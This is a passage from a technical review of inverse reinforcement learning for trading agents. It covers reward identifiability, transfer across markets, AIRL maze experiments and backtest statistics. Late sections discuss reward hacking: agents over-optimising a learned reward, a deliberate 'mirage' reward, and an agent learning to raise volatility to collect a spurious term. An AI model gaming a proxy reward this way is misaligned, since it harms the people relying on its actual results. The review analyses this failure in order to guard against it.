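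Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Quantitative Trading*, combine copying experts with a hand-written reward, the differential Sharpe ratio. Their agent trades Chinese stock-index futures minute by minute and learns from two experts. One is Dual Thrust, a rule that buys when the price rises far enough above the day's opening price and sells when it falls far enough below. The agent trains on this rule's trades before it makes its own. The other expert uses hindsight to buy at each day's lowest price and sell at the highest. The agent copies this expert only when it estimates a higher value for the expert's action than for its own, and these estimates may be wrong.

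In a one-year test on futures for an index of 300 large companies, the agent returned 7.0% without either expert, 20.0% with Dual Thrust's trades, 28.3% with the hindsight expert and 38.3% with both. Dual Thrust, the simple rule it had learned from, returned 43.4% alone. On futures for smaller companies, which the agent had never trained on, it returned 24.7% while Dual Thrust lost 35.6%. This suggests that the agent had learned something more adaptable than the rule, but it can't have recovered a reward, because Liu and colleagues had written the reward themselves.

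Despite its name, transaction-aware IRL, a 2023 method, seems closer to writing a reward by hand than to inferring one from an expert's records. A trader receives a profit only on selling, which leaves the other actions without a clear reward. To address this, the method adds a "wait" action for a trader with no position and uses a reward designed for each action. It did well on profit and risk in backtests on 12 US, UK and Chinese stocks.

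## Can trading records single out one reward, and would it transfer?

Most IRL methods return a reward that explains the recorded trades reasonably well, but many different rewards can explain the same trades. These rewards can imply different best actions for an agent when fees, volatility or forecasts change. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data could single it out. The problems below are failures of identifiability, so collecting more of the same records doesn't solve them.

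### Rewards that fit the same trades

A reward of zero everywhere fits the records of any trader who always acts optimally. Models such as maximum entropy IRL rule it out unless the trader chooses at random, because better actions are more likely under these models. They still can't detect a constant added to every reward. The constant is usually harmless, but an agent that can choose when to stop trading may keep going just to collect it.

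Multiplying every reward by two also leaves the best trades unchanged. In maximum entropy IRL, it makes the model predict more consistent choices, so the records determine only the size of the reward relative to the trader's randomness. This matters if a firm wants to combine the recovered reward with something measured in dollars, such as a new fee. The firm can use records from before and after a fee change to estimate how much reward a dollar is worth. Suppose raising the fee by $1 cuts a trader's odds of buying over holding from 3:1 to 1:1. The natural log of the odds falls by 1.10, so a dollar is worth 1.10 points of reward if the trader looks only one step ahead.

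Potential shaping, the adjustment that AIRL tries to separate from the reward, is harder to deal with. It changes the reward to

r′ = r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi) can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that this never changes which policy is best is short. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

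Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, as long as Φ is zero at the end or discounting makes the last term vanish. The trader's choices don't affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

For example, a trader buys a share at $100, watches it rise to $103 and fall to $101, and then sells. A reward for paper gains gives 3, −2 and 0, while a reward for realised gains gives 0, 0 and 1. Both add up to $1. If γ is 1 and the trader always ends with no position, the two rewards differ only by shaping, with Φ equal to the paper gain on open positions. If a trader then maximised one of them perfectly, nobody could tell which one from the trader's records.

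Shaping is risky when the reward depends on the trader's action but not on its result. Suppose that being long at the end of the step is worth $10 to a trader. An order on exchange A costs $2 and fills 90% of the time, and an order on exchange B costs $1 and fills half the time. The trader expects to gain $7 from A and $4 from B. An observer could also infer that the trader gets $7 for sending an order to A, $4 for sending one to B, and nothing for being long. Both rewards predict the same choices, even if the trader sometimes makes mistakes. But if the two exchanges' fill rates swap, the trader will prefer B, which is now worth $8 to A's $3, while an agent with the second reward will keep sending orders to A. Fu and colleagues make the general point that shaping that was harmless under the old dynamics can lead to the wrong policy under new ones.

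An unknown discount factor adds another ambiguity. Suppose a trader is only just willing to pay a $10 fee to open a position and keep it indefinitely. If the position is worth r per step, its total value is r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so r is $1 if γ is 0.9 and $0.10 if γ is 0.99. If the trader instead had to close the position after five steps, it would be worth about $4.10 in the first case and $0.49 in the second, and only the first would justify a $2 fee.

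### Forecasts and risk aversion

Investing has an ambiguity of its own, because an investor's holdings depend on a forecast that the records usually leave out. An investor who trades off mean against variance puts this fraction of the portfolio into a risky asset:

holding = expected return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected return here is the excess over the risk-free rate. Suppose the investor holds 50% in an asset with 20% volatility, or a variance of 0.04.

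| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's forecast | 4% | 8% |
| Risk aversion | 2 | 4 |
| Holding | 50% | 50% |
| Recommended holding for a new forecast of 6% | 75% | 37.5% |

Both explanations fit the record perfectly. But if a firm puts its own forecast of 6% into each reward, it would buy under one and sell under the other.

A longer record doesn't help identify risk aversion, because each month adds one holding and one unknown forecast for each asset, so there is always one more unknown than there are holdings. If a holding rises from 50% to 75%, the forecast may have risen from 4% to 6% or from 8% to 12%, depending on risk aversion. Changes in volatility don't help either, since the formula predicts the same proportional change in the holding for every level of risk aversion.

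Trading fees can help because the observer knows them and they are measured in money. Suppose the investor plans for one year and pays a fee of 1% of the amount traded. A trade is worth making only if the benefit of moving closer to the ideal holding exceeds the fee. The investor with a risk aversion of 2 would therefore leave any holding between 37.5% and 62.5% alone, while the one with a risk aversion of 4 would do so only between 43.75% and 56.25%. An observer who saw several holdings drift while the forecast stayed the same could tell the two apart. However, investors also fail to trade because of taxes or inattention, and an observer using this method would mistake either for a tolerance of risk. Having the desk log its forecasts when it trades would be simpler and more reliable.

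### Traders who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the trader turns a reward into actions, even if the trader sometimes makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and without assumptions about the planner, any reward can explain it.

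Some explanations that fit a trading record are absurd. A profitable trader might want profit and be good at getting it, want losses and be equally bad at getting them, or want nothing and trade out of habit. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. "Wants nothing and always follows this policy" takes little more than a description of the policy, while a realistic account of human biases is long. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

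They also use an earlier theorem to show how large the loss can be. If any reward is possible, then for any policy an agent follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

In finance we can dismiss the absurd explanations because we know traders want money, but we don't learn that from the trades. Subtler explanations are harder to rule out. Suppose a trader sells shares soon after they rise and keeps shares that have fallen. The trader may enjoy locking in gains, or may want only profit and wrongly expect prices to return to their old level. An agent trained on the first explanation would copy the habit, while one trained on the second would drop it. Watching the trader in more markets might not settle this, because the habit could appear in all of them. The firm could ask whether the trader endorses the habit, which would add the kind of evidence Armstrong and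 Mindermann think observers need.

### What unlimited records can prove

If the observer does know how the trader makes decisions, mathematicians can describe the remaining ambiguity exactly. Cao and colleagues study a trader who follows the maximum entropy model and whose policy, discount factor and dynamics the observer knows perfectly. Every reward that fits has the form

r(s, a) = τ · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · expected v(s′)

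Here π is the trader's policy and τ measures the trader's randomness. For any function v the observer picks, exactly one reward fits the policy and makes v the trader's value function. In the example with two exchanges, the first reward corresponds to a v of 10 for being long and the second to a v of zero.

Counting the unknowns also shows that a policy can't single out one reward. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n remain undetermined. With the 243 states and 30 actions of the E-Mini study, a reward would have 7,290 numbers, and even a perfectly known policy would leave 243 undetermined.

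Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to one policy from six random starting points, in a random problem with ten states and five actions. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but didn't match the true reward. A close fit to past trades is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right reward.

Newer work extends these results but doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when states and actions are continuous, as prices and holdings roughly are, the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never occur. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit and proves how accurately a finite dataset can estimate it, but that reward may not be the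 trader's own.

Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models have the same problem and usually solve it with a normalisation. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) explains that they may fix the reward of one action, or of an outside option, in every state. This makes the answer unique, but it can be a strong assumption. In the running inventory example, a natural normalisation gives the hold action a reward of zero, even though a trader who has four units and does nothing still incurs the inventory penalty. The normalisation would move that penalty into the rewards for buying and selling, and those rewards would be wrong as soon as the dynamics changed.

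### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues prove that a second policy can help if it comes from someone with the same reward but a different discount factor or different dynamics. Each policy allows its own set of shaping adjustments, and the true reward has to fit both policies. If the two sets have only constants in common, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. In their experiment, adding a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95 reduced the errors by about a factor of ten. In 2022, Rolland and colleagues expressed the requirement, for the case where the dynamics differ, as a matrix rank condition that a computer can check.

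The result matters for portfolio models with quadratic rewards, such as the one behind GIRL. Cao and colleagues find that in a one-dimensional problem of this kind, assuming a quadratic reward still leaves two coefficients undetermined, besides the constant. Records from two investors with different discount factors would determine both. GIRL's narrower formula can also determine them, but only if the formula is right.

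Two such investors are hard to find. Two managers with different horizons probably also differ in their attitude to risk. The same trader before and after a change in market rules is a better candidate, although the firm may have changed the trader's limits at the same time.

The end of the trading day may be a more practical source of evidence. Cao and colleagues also consider a person whose reward stays the same but who has a fixed deadline. The person's behaviour changes as time runs out, and observing these changes can replace observing the person in a second environment. This is why the first inventory example used choices made with two steps left and with one. A day trader who must close every position by 4 p.m. gives the observer similar evidence each afternoon. For this to work, the observer has to know what the final position is worth to the trader, and the trader's dislike of inventory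 must not change during the day.

The trader's actions must also have enough influence on the state, which is a serious problem in markets. Suppose two rewards are identical except that one adds $5 for every step on a volatile day. A trader too small to affect volatility will behave the same under both, in this market and in any other where the trader is just as small. So a small trader can never satisfy Rolland and colleagues' condition, however different the two markets are. The extra $5 is harmless if the new agent is also small, but an agent that trades enough to move prices may learn to increase volatility to collect it.

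### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether an ambiguity in the reward matters. It is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result. They also work out which ambiguities remain with different kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. The table omits rewards for events that could never happen.

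| Data | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Choices of a trader who always acts optimally | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a trader who makes random mistakes, and fewer costly ones | Shaping, and how the reward is split among possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Nothing |
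| Noise-free comparisons of stretches of any length | Scale, and sometimes more |

A trader's mistakes are informative because how often the trader takes the second-best action shows how close it is to the best one, whereas perfect choices would show only which action is best. Noisy comparisons are informative for the same reason. But this works only if the noise has exactly the form the method assumes and the observer sees each comparison many times. The fourth row also assumes that people can judge very short stretches, even one step against none at all, which would be an unnatural comparison to ask of a portfolio manager.

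Noise-free rankings can be misleading in finance because they don't reveal attitudes to risk. A manager who always ranks a 2% gain above a 1% gain, and a 1% gain above nothing, might prefer either a guaranteed 1% or a coin toss between 2% and nothing. Ranking funds by realised returns has the same limitation.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the agent will trade in the same market, though noise-free comparisons are the main exception. Moving to a different market is much riskier, partly because the reward can be split among next states in different ways (second row). Suppose that buying a share leads to a gain of $3 or a loss of $1 with equal probability. The expected gain is $1. A reward of −$99 when the price rises and +$101 when it falls has the same expected value, so it explains the trader's purchases equally well. But if the probability of a rise increases to 60%, buying is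 worth $1.40 under the true reward and −$19 under the other one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, then for any expected rewards you choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and produces those values wherever the dynamics change. A designer can prevent this by making the reward depend only on the current state and action, but the reward then includes the expected profit under the old dynamics and won't adjust to the new probabilities. In trading, a better solution is to write the profit term by hand, since profit is a matter of accounting, and use the records only to infer the unknown parts, such as the expert's dislike of holding inventory.

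### Would AIRL's guarantee hold in a market?

AIRL addresses shaping by making the reward depend only on the current state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics connect all the states, a recovered reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment will lead to the right behaviour in all others. Two states are linked if a trader could reach either of them from the same state in one step, and chains of these links must connect all the states. The proof shows that a shaping term can avoid depending on the action only if Φ is the same for all the states that can follow a given state. Since the links connect all the states, Φ must then be constant.

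Cao and colleagues found that the condition is incomplete because it doesn't specify the role of the trader's actions. A trader with only one possible action may pass through every state at random, which links all the states, but watching this trader reveals nothing about the reward. For random dynamics, a simple version of their corrected condition requires at least as many actions with independent effects as possible next states. A trader who can only buy, hold or sell faces far more than three possible next prices, so a small trader's records still can't reveal rewards that depend only on prices.

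Trading fees violate the other main assumption because they depend on the action. A designer could add the previous inventory to the state so that the reward can include the fee one step late, but this would make shaping possible again. If a trader has two units now, the previous inventory will be two in every possible next state, so states with different previous inventories are never linked.

A better approach is to treat the fee as known, subtract it from the reward, and solve for the part that depends only on the state, under the same conditions as before. This works for commissions and exchange fees, but less well for market impact, the cost of moving the price against yourself, because the observer has to estimate it. Any error in that estimate will look like a preference of the trader in the recovered reward.

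### How different do the training markets have to be?

Cao and colleagues' result for two environments assumes that the observer knows both policies perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the result can fail without that knowledge. Its example has two states, and the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in the good one. In both training environments, actions have little or no effect on which state comes next. The two environments still satisfy the rank condition, but a reward with the opposite sign, which gives −1 in the good state, explains both experts almost perfectly because they had almost no control over whether they reached that state. In a new environment where actions do control the state, an agent trained on the reversed reward avoids the good state and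 loses about 4.8 in discounted reward.

They therefore measure how different two environments are by the angle between their sets of shaping adjustments. Their bound on the transfer error is proportional to

(error in explaining the experts) / sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the second of the "principal angles" between the sets. The first is always zero, because both sets contain the constants. If the angle is 6° instead of 60°, the bound is about 90 times larger. So two slightly different markets may be little better than one. For a trader who can't move prices, θ is zero in every pair of markets, since both sets also contain all the rewards that depend only on prices, and the bound doesn't apply at all.

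Even with a large angle, the bound isn't much use for long-horizon trading. In the maximum entropy version, it includes the factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest possible reward, τ measures randomness and H is 1/(1 − γ). If R equals τ and γ is 0.99, this factor alone exceeds 10⁸⁶. The bound is a worst case, so real errors could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

More encouragingly, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward learned in one environment transfers approximately to others that are similar enough, with a bound on the error that grows smoothly with the difference. This supports reusing a recovered reward after a modest change in fill rates, for example, but not in a market crash.

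### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments an observer should choose. Their algorithm first tries each available environment once, then repeatedly picks the one where the expert's behaviour should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. On 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first stage did as well with about 20 trajectories as trying each maze in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes the expert couldn't solve. When the expert couldn't reach any goal and wandered at random, its behaviour showed that it had no preference among the other locations.

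Their theorem divides the error in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks as the expert supplies more trajectories. The second comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any training environment, and no amount of data reduces it. This bound suits small traders better than the earlier one, because a reward that depends only on prices doesn't affect behaviour in the new market either, so it adds no error. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

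One of their comparisons suggests that records from a single market may not be enough to learn a reward that transfers. They trained several methods in randomly generated environments and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. IRL that had seen the expert in only one environment had a worst loss of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for behavioural cloning, so a recovered reward doesn't necessarily transfer better than a copied policy. The active method reduced the worst loss to 0.13.

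Nobody can choose the dynamics of a real exchange, but a firm could put its traders in a simulator and vary the fees, fill rates and deadlines. It could also tell them what returns to expect, so that their forecasts wouldn't be confused with their risk aversion. But people may take more risk with simulated money.

### Errors that transfer makes worse

Even if the conditions for identification hold, the observer has to estimate the reward from limited records and then use it to solve a new problem. Hao and colleagues show that if these steps are done one after the other, errors in the first pass directly into the second. They propose solving the equations for the old and new environments together, so that small errors in the first step's estimate of the expert's values largely cancel out. Limited data about how each environment behaves still makes both approaches less accurate. They tested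 the idea on simulated sepsis treatment, not on markets.

Their guarantee also requires the old records to cover the situations the new policy will encounter. Records from years of calm markets, for example, provide little evidence about a crash. A formula can fill such gaps by extending the pattern, as the squared inventory penalty does for positions larger than any in the records, but the prediction is then based on the formula rather than the trader's recorded behavior.

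All of these theorems also assume a particular model of how the expert chooses. Skalse and colleagues note that real people rarely match such models exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, allow for this by adding an error term that depends on how far the expert is from optimal. This term may be small for random slips that the model already includes, but if a trader sells winners too early every year, it doesn't shrink as the records get longer.

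## How well have recovered rewards carried over to new periods and markets?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a reward recovered from trading records carries over to a new market. Trading studies do report success in later periods and in several countries, but these results are mostly about policies and methods. It helps to separate four tests:

1. **Same policy, later period.** Researchers train an agent and run it unchanged on later data.
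2. **Same method, another market.** They start again with another market's data, so only the recipe carries over.
3. **Same reward, changed dynamics.** They freeze the recovered reward, change how the market behaves and train a new agent.
4. **Same reward, changed costs, capital or constraints.** They freeze the reward, change the fees, the money available or the limits, and train a new agent.

Only the last two tests evaluate the reward. The clone in the first inventory example, which kept buying after the fee doubled, could pass the first test but would fail the fourth.

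Market dynamics do change somewhat in a later period. Hoque and colleagues point out that regulation, technology and the behaviour of other traders keep altering how markets work. But in the first test, the researchers apply the old policy under these changed dynamics without knowing how much they have changed.

| Test | What carries over | Trading studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy, later period | The policy | Halperin, Liu and Zhang (2019 data); Roa-Vicens and colleagues' order-book study with AIRL (April 2018); Orra and colleagues' BRaG (January 2024 to September 2025); Zhou and colleagues' R-DDQN (2021 and 2022) |
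| Same method, another market | The method | Orra and colleagues (US, UK, India and Taiwan) |
| Same reward, changed dynamics | The reward | None found |
| Same reward, changed costs, capital or constraints | The reward | None found |

Some studies came close to testing whether recovered rewards carry over to new periods or markets. Halperin, Liu and Zhang trained a new agent on a recovered reward, but used the same two years of data that had produced the reward. Leukam and colleagues tested recovered parameters in the same simulated market that had produced them. The R-DDQN study changed the cost of short selling, but its reward didn't come from a trader's records.

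An agent can succeed under the original conditions even if it has learned the wrong reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B still chooses A, so its mistake doesn't show until A is unavailable and it chooses C over B.

### How much can a 21-month backtest show?

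Even the first two tests are hard to interpret because returns are noisy. BRaG, the system that imitates a blend of trading strategies before learning from returns, has one of the more careful evaluations, but its test lasted only 21 months.

The uncertainty in its Sharpe ratio is easy to estimate. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ, their average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so its own standard error is about

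1/√T = 1/√1.75 ≈ 0.76

Orra and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 1.472 on the Dow shares. If returns are independent from day to day, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 2.95.

A comparison between two strategies can be more precise than this, because they trade the same shares and have much of their luck in common. If their returns have a correlation of ρ and similar volatility, the standard error of the difference in Sharpe ratios is about

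0.76 · √(2(1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.34. BRaG's lead over its best rival on the Dow was 0.067, a fifth of that. Even a correlation of 0.99 would give a standard error of 0.11. Assuming a correlation of 0.9, the last column below shows how long a test would have to be for each lead to reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

| Market | BRaG's Sharpe ratio | Best rival's | Lead | Years needed |
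|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 1.472 | 1.405 | 0.067 | 171 |
| UK | 1.632 | 1.376 | 0.256 | 12 |
| India | 1.042 | 0.848 | 0.194 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 1.732 | 1.605 | 0.127 | 48 |

The best evidence for BRaG is that it came first out of 17 strategies in all four markets, which would be very unlikely if the strategies were equally good and the markets independent. But share prices in different countries often move together, and researchers usually put more work into their own system than into its rivals.

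BRaG's five agents on the Dow all traded through the same 21 months, so the standard deviation of 0.06 across their training runs reflects only randomness in training, not this uncertainty. It is less than a tenth of the standard error of 0.76.

The order-book study with AIRL by Roa-Vicens and colleagues has the same limitation. With the best expert, AIRL's lead was far larger than the standard deviations of the results (60 for AIRL and 43 for GAIL). But the test covered one share in one month, so the lead might be specific to that April.

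### What else can flatter a backtest?

Choosing shares with hindsight makes any strategy look better. Orra and colleagues used a fixed list of 30 shares in each market from 2010 to 2025: every company in the US and Indian indices, and the 30 largest companies in London and Taiwan. They don't date the lists. If the lists are from 2025, the agents were choosing among companies already known to have survived and grown. Holding the listed shares beat the index in the US (30.6% against 22.8%), India and Taiwan, which is consistent with hindsight, although dividends and different weights could also account for it. In London, holding them did much worse than the index. The competing strategies traded the same shares and would have benefited too, so hindsight casts more doubt on the size of BRaG's returns than on its ranking.

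Testing many strategies can also make one look successful by chance. Suppose researchers try ten strategies with no skill over 21 months. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 on average, because the largest of ten random draws is typically about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. The effect would be smaller if the strategies were similar. Orra and colleagues rightly chose BRaG's settings on separate validation data, but they compared different versions of the system on the same test period as the main result. If any of those comparisons influenced the final design, the test period no longer counts as unseen data.

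BRaG's inputs include each day's closing price, and it also trades at that price. A real trader would have to place the order before knowing the close, or wait until the next day. Daily strategies may lose little from this, but even a small loss could easily account for a gap in Sharpe ratio of 0.067.

Most backtests also ignore the price impact of large orders. This is probably harmless for BRaG, because it started with one million units of currency and traded large companies. Halperin, Liu and Zhang also ignore price impact for mutual funds, where it is more likely to matter. A fund with $10 billion that moves 5% of its money from one sector to another has to sell $500 million of shares and buy $500 million of others. A policy that works with a small account may therefore fail with a large one. The fourth test is needed to find out whether the reward would still lead to good trades at the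 larger size.

### Altered mazes and disabled robots

Researchers outside finance have run the third test. The best-known examples are Fu and colleagues' AIRL experiments with an altered maze and a damaged robot. The reward AIRL recovered worked in the new maze, but with it the damaged robot scored only about 41% of what it scored with the true reward.

These successes depended on restricting the reward to the current state. Fu and colleagues showed this in a small random problem with 16 states and four actions, where they could compute the best policy exactly. A reward that depended only on the state matched the true one. After they changed the transition probabilities, it still led to the best policy, while a reward that also depended on the action led to a policy only slightly better than random. This is discouraging for trading, because fees depend on the action.

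Gleave and colleagues later repeated the maze experiment with their own models and got a much worse result. They learned each reward from synthetic data based on the true reward, then trained new agents on it in both the original and altered mazes and averaged the scores over nine runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward used to train the new agent | Original maze | Altered maze |
|---|---|---|
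| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's rewards failed even in the maze where AIRL had learned them, so the altered wall wasn't the main problem. Yet the agents that had trained alongside these rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as agents with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves those agents made by the end of training, but not for the moves an untrained agent makes. In the trading studies, Roa-Vicens and colleagues scored only the policies that had trained alongside the reward, and such a policy can do well even if its reward would be useless to a new agent.

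The rewards learned from labels and comparisons worked well in both mazes. They were easier to learn because their data described the reward directly, without noise or human error. Still, the result suggests that asking people to compare trades could produce a more reusable reward than watching them trade.

Later papers disagree about what went wrong with AIRL. *EvIL* (2024) concludes that the rewards from modern deep IRL methods "do not admit effective retraining". It proposes fixes that let new agents match the expert, then adds learned shaping terms so that those agents need less training. The resulting method outperformed earlier ones on transfer tasks in unseen environments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) instead attributes the problem to the reinforcement learning algorithms used inside AIRL, whose results vary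 too much from run to run. It uses PPO to learn the reward and soft actor-critic to train the new agent, and reports much better transfer.

Both explanations could be partly right. Training another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm helps distinguish a bad reward from poor learning. In the maze, that agent succeeded, which suggests that AIRL's rewards were mostly at fault.

### What newer retraining experiments found

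Several papers from 2026 train new agents on recovered rewards, but not all of them test those agents under new conditions. *IR³* (2026) recovers a reward from a language model's behaviour and uses it to train another model. The expert scored 4.55 on the true reward, the starting model 2.15 and the retrained model 4.41, so retraining closed about 94% of the gap. Plain imitation reached 3.78, but direct preference optimisation, which doesn't fit a separate reward, reached 4.52. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains new agents on its rewards in a maze and a simulated kitchen, and tests them in the original environments. These experiments check that a recovered reward can train a new agent, which AIRL's rewards in the maze could not do, but they don't test whether the reward transfers to new conditions.

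*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tests learned rewards on new destinations for ships in the Arctic. New PPO agents trained on frozen rewards reached these destinations in 59% of attempts, both with AIRL and with a variant called PEMIRL, compared with 9% for random movement. The policy trained alongside PEMIRL's reward reached them in 4%. This reverses the maze result, so a policy's performance is a poor guide to the quality of the reward it was trained with, whether the policy does well or badly.

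In the Arctic study, new agents trained with a frozen GAIL discriminator reached the destination 62% of the time, though results varied more between runs than with AIRL. This success was surprising because the discriminator's reward should become uninformative once imitation is perfect. Imitation was probably imperfect, so the discriminator still contained useful information. The method that best explained the recorded routes had a success rate of only 35%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so choosing a reward by its fit to past behaviour would have picked an unreliable one.

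Villin and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between learning a reward and copying the expert, having tested both on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. When the training environments differed from one another by uneven amounts, a reward learned in one of them did slightly worse than a policy cloned from the expert. The table adds their results for training environments that differed by about the same amount. Each figure is the worst loss across the new dynamics, so lower is better.

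| Method | Evenly varied training environments | Unevenly varied training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reward learned in ten environments, taking each in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Reward learned in ten environments, choosing the most informative | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Imitation designed to cope with varied dynamics | 0.05 | 0.24 |

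In the evenly varied case, most of the improvement came from seeing the expert in ten environments. A robust imitation method that also used varied dynamics did nearly as well without transferring a reward. In the uneven case, ten environments helped much less unless the algorithm chose among them carefully. A trading firm with records from ten similar years might therefore gain little from the extra nine. The problems were also small, with 20 states and five actions, and the researchers could calculate the best policy for each reward.

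*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how well methods perform when a new policy has to enter situations that are rare in the records. In a simulated recommendation system, it progressively removes each user group's favourite genre from the choices. Behavioural cloning was competitive before the change but got worse as conditions moved further from the original ones. Two IRL methods lost about 17 percentage points of performance for every extra 10% of time the new policy spent outside the recorded situations. A third method, which looks for structure shared across many tasks, showed no clear decline.

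The same paper left two other simulators, a set of rooms and a motorway, out of this test because ordinary behaviour there already covered the features that mattered to the reward, so plausible changes didn't put the agent in unfamiliar situations. In trading, some changes probably lead to unfamiliar situations and others don't. A slightly higher fee leads to familiar positions, while a crash can leave an agent with losses and prices that no record covers. Pooling records from many traders might help in unfamiliar situations if the traders' preferences have something in common.

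Better estimates don't always produce much better decisions. Hao and colleagues simulated sepsis treatment in a new environment with different dynamics, discounting and randomness. Their joint method reduced one measure of error in the estimated values by 92%, from 83.4 to 6.7, compared with recovering the reward first and then planning with it. But the loss from the resulting decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Correcting many of the errors evidently didn't change which treatment ranked best. In trading, a far more accurate reward could likewise bring hardly any extra profit.

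### What happens when an agent optimises a learned reward too hard?

A learned reward is usually most accurate in situations like those in the records. An agent that maximises it searches for the highest scores, including those that are too high by mistake. Past a certain point, further training can raise the agent's score on the learned reward while lowering its score on the true one.

As an extreme case, Gleave and colleagues changed the maze's true reward near one spot that the expert almost never approached, creating a "mirage" that gave more reward than the real goal. A new agent trained on this reward scored −30.4 in the original maze, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward. Because they added the flaw deliberately, the result shows how much damage a small error can do but not how often IRL makes such errors. *Does Latent Context Help?* describes one of its results with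 learned rewards as consistent with "reward hacking under optimization pressure", but a record of true performance rising and then falling during training would be stronger evidence.

A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from the expert's behaviour. The G-learner does this with its reference policy, and the parameter β sets how far the agent may depart from it. An illustration shows why the strength of the penalty matters. Suppose each unit of a share has an expected gain of $8 and the true λ, the dislike of inventory, is 1. The best position is then four units. The expert was cautious and held two units on average, with a standard deviation of one. An observer wrongly recovers a λ of 0.5. If the agent trades for one step and its positions follow a normal distribution, the results are:

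| β | Average position | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (copies the expert) | 2.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 29.8 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 31.8 | 4.0 |
| No penalty | 8.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks at a moderate penalty. With real traders, nobody can see the true reward, so the designer has to choose β some other way. A strong penalty can also reduce what the agent earns. If the observer had recovered the correct λ, an agent with no penalty would earn 16.0, while one with a β of 0.5 would earn only 14.5.

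The penalty can also hurt transfer. When fees or volatility change, the expert's old positions may no longer make sense, and a penalty for leaving them discourages the agent from adapting. Halperin, Liu and Zhang fitted their reference policy to the average and spread of sector trades in the training data, so a large β would let their agent move further from the managers' past habits. But they don't report how different values of β affected the 2019 results, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped.

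### Comparing rewards directly

Training new agents is slow, and a failure may be the training algorithm's fault. If the true reward is known, as it is when the expert is simulated, researchers can compare it with the recovered one directly. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure for this called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has three steps:

1. Choose a broad set of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and a next state s′.
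2. Remove potential shaping from both rewards.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards across those transitions, and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

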